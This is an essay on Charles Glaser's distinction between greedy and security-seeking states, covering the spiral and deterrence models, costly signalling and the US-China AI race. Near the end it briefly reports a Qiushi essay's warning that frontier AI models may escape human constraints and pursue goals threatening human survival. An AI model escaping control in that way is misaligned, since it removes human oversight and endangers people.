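# Charles Glaser on greedy and security-seeking states, and what the distinction says about AI races

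## The difference between greedy and security-seeking states

Charles Glaser is an American political scientist who studies why powerful states arm, compete and sometimes fight. He is a senior fellow at MIT's Security Studies Program and professor emeritus at George Washington University, according to the Cato Institute podcast *Security Dilemmas, Great Powers, & International Order*. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he sets out a theory of when a state should compete or cooperate with a rival.

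Much of Glaser's theory depends on the distinction between security-seeking and greedy states. A security seeker wants only to keep what it has safe. A greedy state is willing to accept losses or run risks to expand for reasons other than security, such as nationalism, prestige, ideology or a ruler's ambition. "Greedy" is a technical term here and implies no moral judgment. The distinction matters in any arms race, including the one many people see between the United States and China in AI, because a build-up that holds back a greedy rival can frighten a security-seeking one into arming further.

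### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Glaser belongs to the realist school of international relations, which explains great powers' behavior largely by power and by "anarchy", the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements or stop them from using force. He also treats each state as a single rational actor with a well-defined national interest. In his university's magazine, GW Research (2011), he admits that this is clearly inaccurate but defends it as a simplification that isolates the pressure the international system puts on states. A state's fear or greed is therefore shorthand for the aims on which its government acts.

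Under anarchy, states with no aggressive aims toward one another can still become enemies. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gave the standard account, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. States can rarely protect themselves the way a householder does with window bars, which don't threaten the neighbors.

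Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet of that size could also raid a coast, block a country's trade or cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British government objected that such a fleet could only be an offensive weapon. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the Germans also knew that in any quarrel their trade and colonies were vulnerable to the Royal Navy, whatever the British intended.

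### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two views that had divided analysts for years about what a government should conclude when a rival arms. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened. Each side arms to feel safe and mistakes the other's arming for hostility, so a government should reassure its rival. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and will do so wherever it meets weakness, so a government should stand firm.

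The deterrence model makes many assumptions, which Glaser (1992) spells out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*. It assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and fully understands that the defender means it no harm. It also assumes that the adversary sees concessions as weakness and carries that judgment from one dispute to the next, so backing down over something small reduces the defender's credibility over something large. Glaser warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which is not firmly committed to any of these assumptions.

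Two states can fall into a spiral of arming against each other even if neither is greedy or stupid. Suppose that country A, a security seeker, enlarges its army and assumes everyone knows it is harmless. Country B cannot be so sure, and enlarges its own army. A's only mistake is to believe that B knew A was harmless and so had no reason to respond, but this leads A to conclude that B must be greedy, and A then arms in earnest. In *Fear Factor*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Glaser (2024) finds this dynamic in the "pivot to Asia" under President Obama. Washington shifted forces towards East Asia as China's conventional forces grew. Beijing thought the American forces already there were ample for their stated purpose, and took the extra ones as a sign of aggression.

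Once we distinguish greedy states from security-seeking ones, the deterrence and spiral models describe different kinds of rivals instead of competing as theories of world politics. The deterrence model fits a greedy state that feels safe, and the spiral model fits a security seeker that feels unsafe. In GW Research, Glaser interprets the main American debate of the Cold War this way. Hawks thought that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion and wanted stronger forces to deter it, while doves thought that it was largely insecure and wanted policies that would calm it. The distinction clarifies the debate, but it doesn't show which kind of rival a state faces, and hawks and doves disagreed about this while looking at the same missiles.

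### Why "greedy" does not mean "revisionist"

Glaser chose the awkward term "greedy" because, as he explained in 1992, "expansionist" and "aggressor" blur the difference between states that expand for security and states that expand for other reasons. The usual opposite, "status quo state", is also misleading, because a country content with its borders may still launch a war if it thinks it cannot otherwise hold them. Its neighbours may therefore still need to deter it.

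A revisionist state tries to change the existing distribution of territory or power. The term describes the state's behaviour, which can be motivated by greed or by fear. Jervis explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly by the wish to secure supplies that an enemy could cut off in wartime. He also quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found some new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting "further and further away from India". Both empires had other motives too, and Jervis does not claim otherwise. But a state can keep expanding for a long time while its leaders sincerely talk about defence.

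The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence about 1914. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and provoked the war deliberately. Glaser notes that even if they are right, the spiral model could still hold, because its critics would also have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's wish for war.

Conduct can mislead in the other direction too. A greedy state that faces strong defences may keep still for decades, and its good behaviour then reflects the defences and not its contentment. So neither a record of expansion nor a record of peace settles what a state is after. (Glaser's own magazine prose is looser than his definitions. In GW Research he describes greedy states as the ones that want to revise the status quo, and worries that Iran "might be a revisionist state" where his stricter vocabulary would call for "greedy".)

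### States that are both greedy and insecure

A rival state can be greedy, insecure, both or neither, and a greedy state usually wants to be safe as well.

| Rival | Why it might expand | Arming against it | Showing restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker, feels safe | No reason | Wastes money and may create fear | Keeps things quiet |
| Security seeker, feels unsafe (spiral model) | Fear | Feeds the fear | Eases the fear |
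| Greedy, feels safe (deterrence model) | Gain | Holds it back | Tempts it |
| Greedy, feels unsafe | Gain and fear | Makes attack costlier but feeds the fear | Eases the fear but makes attack cheaper |

In his 1992 article, Glaser identifies the last row, the state that is both greedy and insecure, as the most important case that Jervis's two models miss. This case is difficult because a stronger deterrent discourages aggression but also gives the rival a new reason to want a buffer zone or a quick war. Restraint removes that reason but does less to deter the rival from pursuing its ambitions. Which effect is larger depends on the circumstances. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser allows that restraint towards a greedy but frightened state may still be worthwhile if the reduction in fear outweighs the loss of military strength. He says unilateral concessions to a greedy state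 that already feels safe are always a mistake.

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser suggests that Russia may be the main current example of a state that is both greedy and insecure. On this reading, the Kremlin believes that Ukraine belongs to Russia and also feels threatened by the expansion of NATO, the Western military alliance. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up on NATO expansion might only have delayed it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead raised the prospect of membership without granting it, which may have frightened Russia without deterring it. Glaser is right to put all this conditionally, because analysts still dispute how much of what the Kremlin says about NATO is sincere.

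Glaser observes that a rival with both greedy and security-seeking motives can call for the same policies as a rival whose motives are unknown. The two problems still differ, because better intelligence can resolve uncertainty about a rival's motives but helps little if the rival has both. Glaser also points out that greed comes in degrees, so a state can be slightly greedy and very frightened, or the reverse.

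### Motives, material conditions and information

In Glaser's 2010 theory, a state chooses its strategy based on three groups of variables. One is its own motives. Another is material, and includes its power relative to the rival and the offence–defence balance, which is how much a state must spend to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. A wide ocean or a nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike lets a weaker country hold off a much stronger one.

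The remaining group is information, above all what the state knows about its rival's motives. Realists had tended to neglect this, but Glaser uses an example to show why it matters. The United States worries far more about a nuclear weapon that Iran might build than about Great Britain's established arsenal, and the number of warheads cannot explain the difference. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), he similarly argues that Western European states did not band together against the United States after the Cold War partly because they were confident that it had no aggressive designs on them. If they had believed that it wanted to control Europe, they could have unified further and used their combined resources to resist.

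Glaser reaches a milder conclusion than most realists. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of the school, argued that anarchy makes states wary of cooperation because a partner may cheat. John Mearsheimer goes further, arguing that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and so have strong reason to gather power whenever they can. Glaser denies that anarchy generally pushes states toward competition. He argues that a security seeker's best choice may be restraint, arming or even war, depending on material conditions and its beliefs about the rival. The disagreement also affects policy. Mearsheimer's argument led him to favour slowing China's economic growth, while realists closer to Glaser called for caution over missile defences.

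Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, rejects two premises of Glaser's theory. He does not find the offence–defence balance a useful concept or think that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. Setting those objections aside, he argues that Glaser describes what rational states should do, yet by Glaser's own account great powers often behave recklessly. In GW Research, Glaser lists three arms races that left the states that chose them less secure: Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. The first government to follow Glaser's advice would therefore face reckless states. Mearsheimer argues that such a government might sensibly accumulate power and should seriously consider preventive war.

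Glaser had addressed part of this in 2003. He wrote that when states misjudge their situation, realism needs a second theory to explain the misjudgement, and that the two theories are compatible. This fairly answers the charge that his theory explains too little, but it doesn't solve the problem facing Mearsheimer's first mover, which has to worry about a rival's competence as well as its motives.

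### Schweller's objection

Another realist, Randall Schweller, criticised the security dilemma on different grounds in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*. He argued that if every state wanted only security, states would have little to fear from each other. If a state is greedy, its neighbours face an ordinary threat rather than a security dilemma. On this view, greedy states cause the conflict, and the security dilemma seems to exist only in theory.

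Glaser replies in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a state may arm even when its rival is not greedy, because it cannot rule out that the rival is. Even a state that was certain about its rival's current government could still worry about later ones, since, as Jervis had stressed, leaders cannot bind their successors to the goals they hold now.

Glaser adds in a footnote that even if B knows for certain that A wants only security, B may still have reason to worry, because a frightened security seeker can choose war to make itself safer. To stop worrying completely, B would also have to know that A is not afraid of B.

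This seems right, and it defeats the claim that states have nothing to fear unless one of them is actually greedy. But Schweller still has a point, because it is hard to see how the fear would start if nobody could imagine a greedy state. Much of Glaser's account depends on the possibility of greed, even when no greedy state is present. A state that is both greedy and frightened is a counterexample to the claim that a greedy rival removes the security dilemma, since precautions against such a state can still make it more dangerous.

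### Is wanting Taiwan greedy?

Glaser thinks most of the relationship between the United States and China should be manageable. The Pacific makes it virtually impossible for either to invade the other, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive an attack. In 2011 he called the prospects for peace "quite good". Taiwan was the exception he worried about most, and it still is.

Taiwan is a hard case for Glaser's definitions. The island governs itself, so relative to the present arrangement, a Chinese takeover would be expansion. If Beijing would want Taiwan even without any threat to China, its motive is greedy in Glaser's technical sense. But the Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of its homeland, and on that premise, preventing independence means keeping what China already has, as a security seeker does. The definition of a security seeker depends on agreement about who has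 what. The parties don't agree on this, and more information about China's motives wouldn't settle it.

In *Fear Factor* Glaser largely accepts this. He writes that Chinese officials see the possible use of force over Taiwan as a matter of security. Washington takes no position on the island's final status but rejects force as a way to settle it. He concludes that the situation is, strictly speaking, a dispute about the political status quo and how the parties may change it, rather than a security dilemma. But the dynamics of the security dilemma make the dispute worse. Even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan alarm Beijing, because they could embolden the island to declare independence and would weaken China's power to coerce it.

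In *Scared Strait*, a commentary republished by the research organisation RAND, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) also deny that China and Taiwan are in a security dilemma, though they allow that China and the United States may be. They were answering Bonnie Glaser (not Charles Glaser), Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, who had argued that Washington and Taipei do too little to assure Beijing of their intentions. Kuo and colleagues call China a determined revisionist that undoubtedly aims to control Taiwan politically. They say concessions would invite further aggression, so Taiwan needs to show strength.

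The argument is well supported for Taiwan itself, which can hardly reassure a government that demands the island. The inference that concessions would invite further aggression because China is revisionist is weaker. It holds if China is greedy and wants more than Taiwan. If Beijing wants only Taiwan, a concession there would be terrible for the Taiwanese but might leave Japan and South Korea no less safe.

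Charles Glaser has come to accept a version of that bargain. In 2011 he wrote only that Washington might need to consider revising its Taiwan policy. In 2024 he described two bad options: keep the US commitment to Taiwan and risk a major war, or end it and perhaps invite an invasion. His book *Retrench, Defend, Compete* argues for ending it, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's announcement (2025). He would also strengthen alliances with Japan and South Korea and drop nuclear and conventional weapons policies that provoke China unnecessarily. China could still have some greedy motives under this proposal, but they would have to be weak enough for those alliances to deter once Beijing no longer had an American commitment to Taiwan to fear.

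## Choosing between arming and restraint when motives are unknown

Governments usually have to decide whether to arm before they know whether a rival is greedy. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson put such a problem to Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, which was considering a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. He wrote that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. Nicholson favoured building because the worst outcome for Britain was for Russia alone to have a railway. Jervis, who prints the memorandum in a footnote, notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

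### The odds at which restraint pays

Jervis compares choices like this to the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay in place, they catch a stag. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Similarly, two security-seeking states both prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. A greedy state's preferences are closer to those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does best by arming while the other is disarmed.

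Suppose a security seeker doesn't know which kind of rival it has. In this invented example, which is not Glaser's own, it gets 4 if both states show restraint, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Let p be the chance that the rival is a security seeker who will show restraint, and assume that a greedy rival always arms. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

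A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore arm. If both states are security seekers and reason this way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4, even though neither has made a mistake.

Doubt about a rival's motives is not proof of greed, though. Jervis had suggested that states often cannot read motives from a rival's forces and so tend to assume the worst. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser calls that inference flawed, because a state that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate. He also warns that worst-case assumptions can support policies that are too provocative. In the example, a state with p at 0.8 would average 2.8 by arming and 3.2 by holding back.

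### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the example, that fear corresponds to the payoff for restraint while the rival arms. This payoff depends heavily on the offence–defence balance.

| Condition | Payoff for restraint when the rival arms | Restraint is better when |
|---|---|---|
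| Offence is strong | −4 | p > 6/7 |
| Starting example | 0 | p > 2/3 |
| Defence is strong | 1.5 | p > 1/3 |

A state that thinks the odds are even should arm in the first two conditions and hold back in the third, even though its opinion of the rival is the same in all three. When defence is strong enough, restraint can make sense even towards a rival that will probably arm.

Jervis gives the example of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor had made his aims clear and then stop him. Austria had strong powers on every side and would already be in grave danger by then, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of weaker neighbours. Britain rejected the idea. Jervis also describes the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought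 the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe, so the two camps could have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed completely about Soviet motives.

The relationship is less tidy than the table suggests. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for offence can sometimes lead to better outcomes. The table changes only one payoff, but strong offence may also make a mutual build-up more dangerous. If lone restraint pays −4 and mutual arming pays −3 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 1/2, which is lower than in the starting example. Arming no longer offers much protection, so the state has less to lose by holding back. (These numbers are also invented and do not come from Trager's model.)

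A state may be able to protect itself without threatening anyone, but this depends on distinguishability, which is how well its rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If the rival can see that fortresses are purely defensive, a security seeker can build them to make unilateral restraint less dangerous, and the rival has no need to respond. If the same tanks would serve for defence and invasion, the rival can't tell from a purchase which one the state intends. In GW Research, Glaser writes that the security dilemma can be particularly severe when a state preparing to defend itself seems to act just like one preparing to attack, and that the effect is worse when attack is easy.

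Even when other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, buying offensive weapons doesn't prove that a state is greedy. Glaser lists several reasons why a pure security seeker might buy them. Offence may be much more effective than defence, or the state may have promised to protect distant allies. It may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or want to deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack. The United States has allies across the Pacific, so it would have reason to buy some offensive forces whatever its motives.

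### What the rival believes

In the example, p combines the chance that the rival is a security seeker with the chance that such a rival will hold back. A frightened security seeker may arm, so a state also has to consider what its rival believes about it.

Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure its rival is a security seeker, but thinks a security-seeking rival would be only 80 per cent likely to show restraint. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. That is just below 2/3, so the government should arm. If it could convince a security-seeking rival that it was harmless, p would rise to 0.8 and restraint would be the better choice. The government therefore has a selfish reason to ease the rival's fear.

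Arming tends to increase a rival's suspicion. Drawing on work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, Glaser explains that this reaction can be rational even when both states seek only security. A state that already feels safe has little defensive reason to arm, so if the rival thinks the state may feel safe, it can treat the build-up as some evidence of greed. Glaser adds that the rival may instead conclude that the state demands a very high level of security, which could make that state harder to deter.

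Democracies may be especially prone to overestimate how well a rival understands their motives. Open debate in a democracy can give outsiders valuable information about its motives, because a government cannot easily stage the whole debate to deceive them. But a democracy that assumes its rival has learned more than it has can start a spiral, because it will mistake the rival's fearful response for greed.

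The example has only one round, so it leaves out these effects on later decisions. Glaser acknowledges a similar limitation in his own use of game theory. He argues that a security seeker facing a greedy state may come to value expansion, because taking territory could make it safer. Its preferences would then change from those of the Stag Hunt to those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some game theorists told him that payoffs should not vary with the opponent, and he agreed that an adequate version would need several rounds.

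### How costly signals reveal motives

A government does little to reassure its rival by saying it wants peace, because a greedy government would say the same. An action is better evidence of a government's motives if a government with different motives would find it too damaging to its own interests.

Suppose a state thinks that its rival is equally likely to be greedy or a security seeker. Security seekers always send a certain signal, and greedy states send it with probability q. After seeing the signal, the state should raise its estimate that the rival is a security seeker from 1/2 to 1/(1 + q). If greedy states always send the signal, q is 1 and the estimate stays at 1/2. If they send it a quarter of the time, the estimate rises to 0.8. It passes the 2/3 threshold only when q is below 1/2. (This assumes that a security seeker who sends the signal will also show restraint.)

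Whether a greedy state sends the signal depends on what it would lose and gain by doing so. Suppose a security seeker loses 1 by signalling, a greedy state loses 5, and each gains 3 from being trusted. Signalling would leave the security seeker 2 better off and the greedy state 2 worse off, so only security seekers signal, and anyone who sees the signal knows which type sent it. The losses might differ like this if the signal meant scrapping an invasion force, since a greedy state would also give up the conquests it hoped for.

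But trust may be worth more to a greedy state, which can exploit it. If the greedy state loses 5 by sending the signal and gains 6 by deceiving its rival, it comes out 1 ahead, so it sends the signal too. This is most likely when offence is strong and a rival that lowers its guard is easy to defeat. Strong offence can therefore raise both the level of trust a state needs and the reward for pretending to be trustworthy. When defence is strong, restraint may also reveal little, because a greedy state loses little by renouncing attacks that would have failed. But a state then needs less reassurance.

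### Arms control, unilateral defence and unilateral restraint

Mearsheimer credits *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95) with establishing Glaser as a leading defensive realist, a realist who thinks the international system often rewards restraint. In the article, Glaser sets out three military policies that a security seeker can use to escape the security dilemma.

With arms control, both states accept limits, so neither has to restrain itself alone. A treaty that limits offensive forces can also reveal motives, because a greedy state gives up more by signing it. The danger is that one state might cheat. Jervis thinks cooperation has the best chance when a state would not suffer greatly if its partner cheated but would lose a lot in the long run if the agreement collapsed. In his 2003 essay, Glaser argues that international institutions can help by providing information that reduces the harm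 from cheating.

Under unilateral defence, a state shifts its forces towards defence without waiting for an agreement. This is the most attractive policy where defence is cheap and easy to recognise, because the state can stay well protected while it makes the shift. Where offence is much cheaper than defence, a state that relies on defence must spend more or accept some danger.

Unilateral restraint means keeping fewer forces than the state would otherwise think it needed. This can be strong evidence of good intentions because it is risky, but it is also the easiest policy for a greedy rival to exploit. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a cautious version in which a state makes a series of small concessions and invites its rival to match them. The state would lose little if the rival did nothing. But a greedy rival could also match a small concession without giving up much,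 so the early steps would reveal little about its motives.

The rival's response can also signal its motives. Glaser notes in GW Research that a security seeker can show that it isn't greedy by reciprocating cooperation when it would otherwise have built up its arms.

### Rational and excessive arming

Arming can still be the right choice. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. If the state's situation requires a build-up, arming is the best policy even if it might provoke a war. Glaser calls a build-up that the situation does not require "suboptimal". Such a build-up, and any race that follows, makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely.

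The distinction complicates the question of whether arms races cause wars. Races may often come before wars because dangerous situations produce both. Blaming the race for a war requires showing that a state had a better option at the time. In the example, a state is right to arm when p is 1/2, even if historians later discover that its rival was harmless, but arming when p is 0.8 would be excessive.

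Glaser applied this test to the German and Japanese naval races and the American nuclear build-up that he later criticised in his book, and to the German army before 1914 and the American navy between the world wars. He found that nearly all the states had made themselves less secure by arming, a result that Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for Austria's defence ministry, calls surprising. Pankratz finds the argument coherent but doubts how far such cases can guide policy now, because the analysis assumes great powers of roughly equal standing and does not cover small states.

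Glaser and other defensive realists consider some past governments reckless, but Mearsheimer often thinks those governments calculated sensibly and sometimes got it wrong. This is a serious difficulty for the test, because historians cannot observe the chance that a rival would have held back. The test's verdicts are most convincing where a build-up would have been unwise under almost any reasonable estimate of that chance.

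### Can states know each other's intentions?

Everything so far assumes that states can learn something useful about their rivals. Mearsheimer denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, has made the fullest case for this pessimism. His *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force, and argues that only that state knows them. Even in a democracy, a handful of people make such plans and can lie about them.

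Rosato finds indirect evidence no better. Scholars with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even knowing a state's goal might not help much, because a security seeker may plan to make itself safe by eliminating its rivals. Great powers seldom make large arms cuts, because these could leave them vulnerable. Defensive weapons don't establish a state's motives either. Delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and great powers have several missions that require both offensive and defensive weapons. Glaser lists reasons for a security seeker to buy offensive weapons, which supports Rosato's last point.

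Rosato had set out the argument at greater length in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied in *Correspondence* (2015). Glaser and Kydd had both developed theories in which a state can learn about its rival's motives from costly actions. The state can then act on evidence well short of certainty. In the example, it needs to be more than 6/7 sure when offence is strong but only more than 1/3 sure when defence is strong. Rosato's objection is therefore powerful in the first case and much weaker in the second. He concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China's rise continues. That seems too strong if, as Glaser argues, the Pacific and nuclear weapons give both countries a large defensive advantage.

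Rosato (2021), in *Against Optimism*, also considers whether several weak clues could together be a reliable guide, and rejects the idea. Weak clues can add up, however, if they are independent. Suppose a greedy state is half as likely as a security seeker to produce a given clue. If a government starts with a probability of 1/2 that a state is a security seeker, one clue raises it to 2/3, two independent clues to 4/5 and three to 8/9. But a greedy state trying to look peaceful may fake all three, in which case they are not independent and the second and third add little. A government would do better to look for clues that a single deception could not produce together.

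Rosato considers changes in intentions an even bigger problem than hidden intentions, since even the same leaders may reconsider when the balance of power shifts. Glaser accepts, as in his reply to Schweller, that a state can never rule out such changes. A costly signal from today's government is weak evidence about a government twenty years from now. A state can keep enough defence in reserve to rearm if the rival changes, but this is feasible only if it would notice the change in time.

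A state can become more dangerous even if its motives stay the same. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, in *What Does China Want?* (2025), interpreted Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing's intentions have not changed. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, in *Correspondence* (2026), reply that even if China's goals are the same, its tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown. If they are right, an accurate estimate of China's motives from ten years ago could be a poor guide to what it will do now.

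### Criticism of the rational, unitary state

Glaser's theory also assumes that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker. Several scholars examined his book in a 2011 issue of *Security Studies*. Copeland (2011) shared Glaser's rationalist starting point but questioned how widely the theory applied and how much it could explain. Mearsheimer argued that governments would have to change radically before they behaved as Glaser recommends, and that Glaser does not explain how this would happen. He contrasted Glaser with Jack Snyder, who attributes reckless policies to domestic politics. Snyder argues that states are especially prone to foolish expansion when powerful interest groups trade support for one another's projects.

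Glaser responded to the critics in the same issue, in *Defending RTIP Without Offending Unnecessarily* (2011). In GW Research, he defended the assumption that states act rationally as a useful simplification. This is a fair answer to the complaint that real governments often do something else, because advice can be sound even when governments ignore it. The defence is weaker when the rival behaves irrationally, since Glaser's advice in the book is for a state "facing a rational adversary", in a passage Mearsheimer quotes.

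Part of the theory still holds without that condition. In the example, p is the chance that the rival will hold back. A government can lower p if the rival seems reckless, as well as if it seems greedy, and could use a theory like Snyder's to decide by how much. The argument for costly signals is harder to defend without the condition, because it assumes that a greedy state compares the cost of a signal with the gain from deceit, and that the state receiving the signal draws the right conclusion. If rival factions control different parts of a government, one may agree to scrap weapons while another plans to use the ones that remain.

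## What arguments for an AI race assume about motives

The usual argument for an American race to advanced AI has two premises. The first is that whoever first builds a powerful enough system may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The second is that China will pursue that advantage whatever the United States does. The conclusion is that an American lead is safer than American restraint.

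The second premise is a prediction about what China will do, and it doesn't include a motive. China might race because it wants to dominate others or because it fears that others will dominate it, and Glaser's theory supports different policies in the two cases. Most people arguing about AI don't use his vocabulary, so sorting their claims into greed and fear is an inference from the theory.

### The argument since 2024

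The argument took its present form in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote both in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they accept the argument's premises but argue that these count against racing.

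Late that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, reports Lovely's criticism and adds that race advocates usually also assume, without saying so, that American dominance would be good. This is an assumption about American motives, and the Chinese government has no reason to accept it.

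Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer. A country with a healthy lead could give up part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make sure its systems did what people wanted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this assumes China would let the United States get that far without attacking, and that the leading government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that desire in the Trump administration.

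President Trump gave a short official version of the argument for racing in September 2026. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Amodei had said the day before that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump's argument assumes that only one side can win, but not that China is greedy in Glaser's sense.

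### Greed, fear or no race at all

If China is greedy, an American pause gives it time to catch up, so the United States should stay ahead. If China is seeking security, racing makes it more afraid, and Washington should look for ways to reassure it. A third view is that China is not racing to superintelligence. In that case, an American attempt to win the race could prompt China to join it.

Rendall and colleagues cautiously take the third position. They write that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that the secrecy of the nuclear arms race is missing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, as concluding that the story of China being locked in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Mateusz found that, as of early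 2025, AI was one priority among many for the Chinese Communist Party, which seemed mostly interested in particular applications. The Party did want AI to expand its economic, political and military power, but that falls well short of seeking world domination.

This is decent evidence of what China has said but weaker evidence of what it wants, because a government that had decided to race might keep quiet about it. Such a government would have more trouble hiding its data centres, so advocates of an AI race should be able to point to them.

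Some evidence suggests that China is racing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. In a Chinese commentary, Zhou Li writes that the technical gap with the United States keeps narrowing and that every major country treats AI as a way to gain a dominant position in future development (周, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*). So the claim that China isn't racing seems better supported for the state than for its companies, and for superintelligence than for AI in general.

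In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay also blames unnamed countries for lowering trust between major powers by treating AI as a security matter and imposing export controls. A follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for keeping AI under human control and opposes placing one country's security above another's.

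jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Its warning is consistent with official policy. In 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who works on international AI safety, says that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published that September, names loss of control as a risk.

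None of this shows whether China is greedy. A greedy government could sincerely fear losing control of AI, and it could complain about export controls as much as a security-seeking one. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of what Chinese elites believe than of what they want, and those beliefs matter a great deal.

China's reaction to American progress also fails to distinguish greed from fear. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, treats China's strategy as an open question but predicts that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would "likely flip into racing mode overnight". A frightened China would do that, but so would a greedy one that had been waiting to see whether superintelligence was achievable. An American slowdown would be more informative, because only a frightened China would have a reason to relax.

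### American aims as seen from Beijing

Beijing has the same problem judging Washington's motives. Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the AI competition has many of the features of Herz's security dilemma. No binding treaty governs the technology, and neither country trusts the other's intentions. Washington's AI Action Plan refers to "winning the AI race", and the United States has tightened its investment screening and export controls and put Chinese firms on a trade blacklist. Xiao writes that these look to Beijing like attempts to contain China's AI development and "preserve U.S. hegemony".

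The two descriptions are in some tension, because a country bent on hegemony for its own sake is greedy in Glaser's sense. They are compatible if Beijing is misreading a frightened Washington, but Xiao never argues that Washington fears for its safety. Xiao says that American policymakers feared a challenge to their country's global leadership, and a state can want leadership either as a means to safety or for its own sake.

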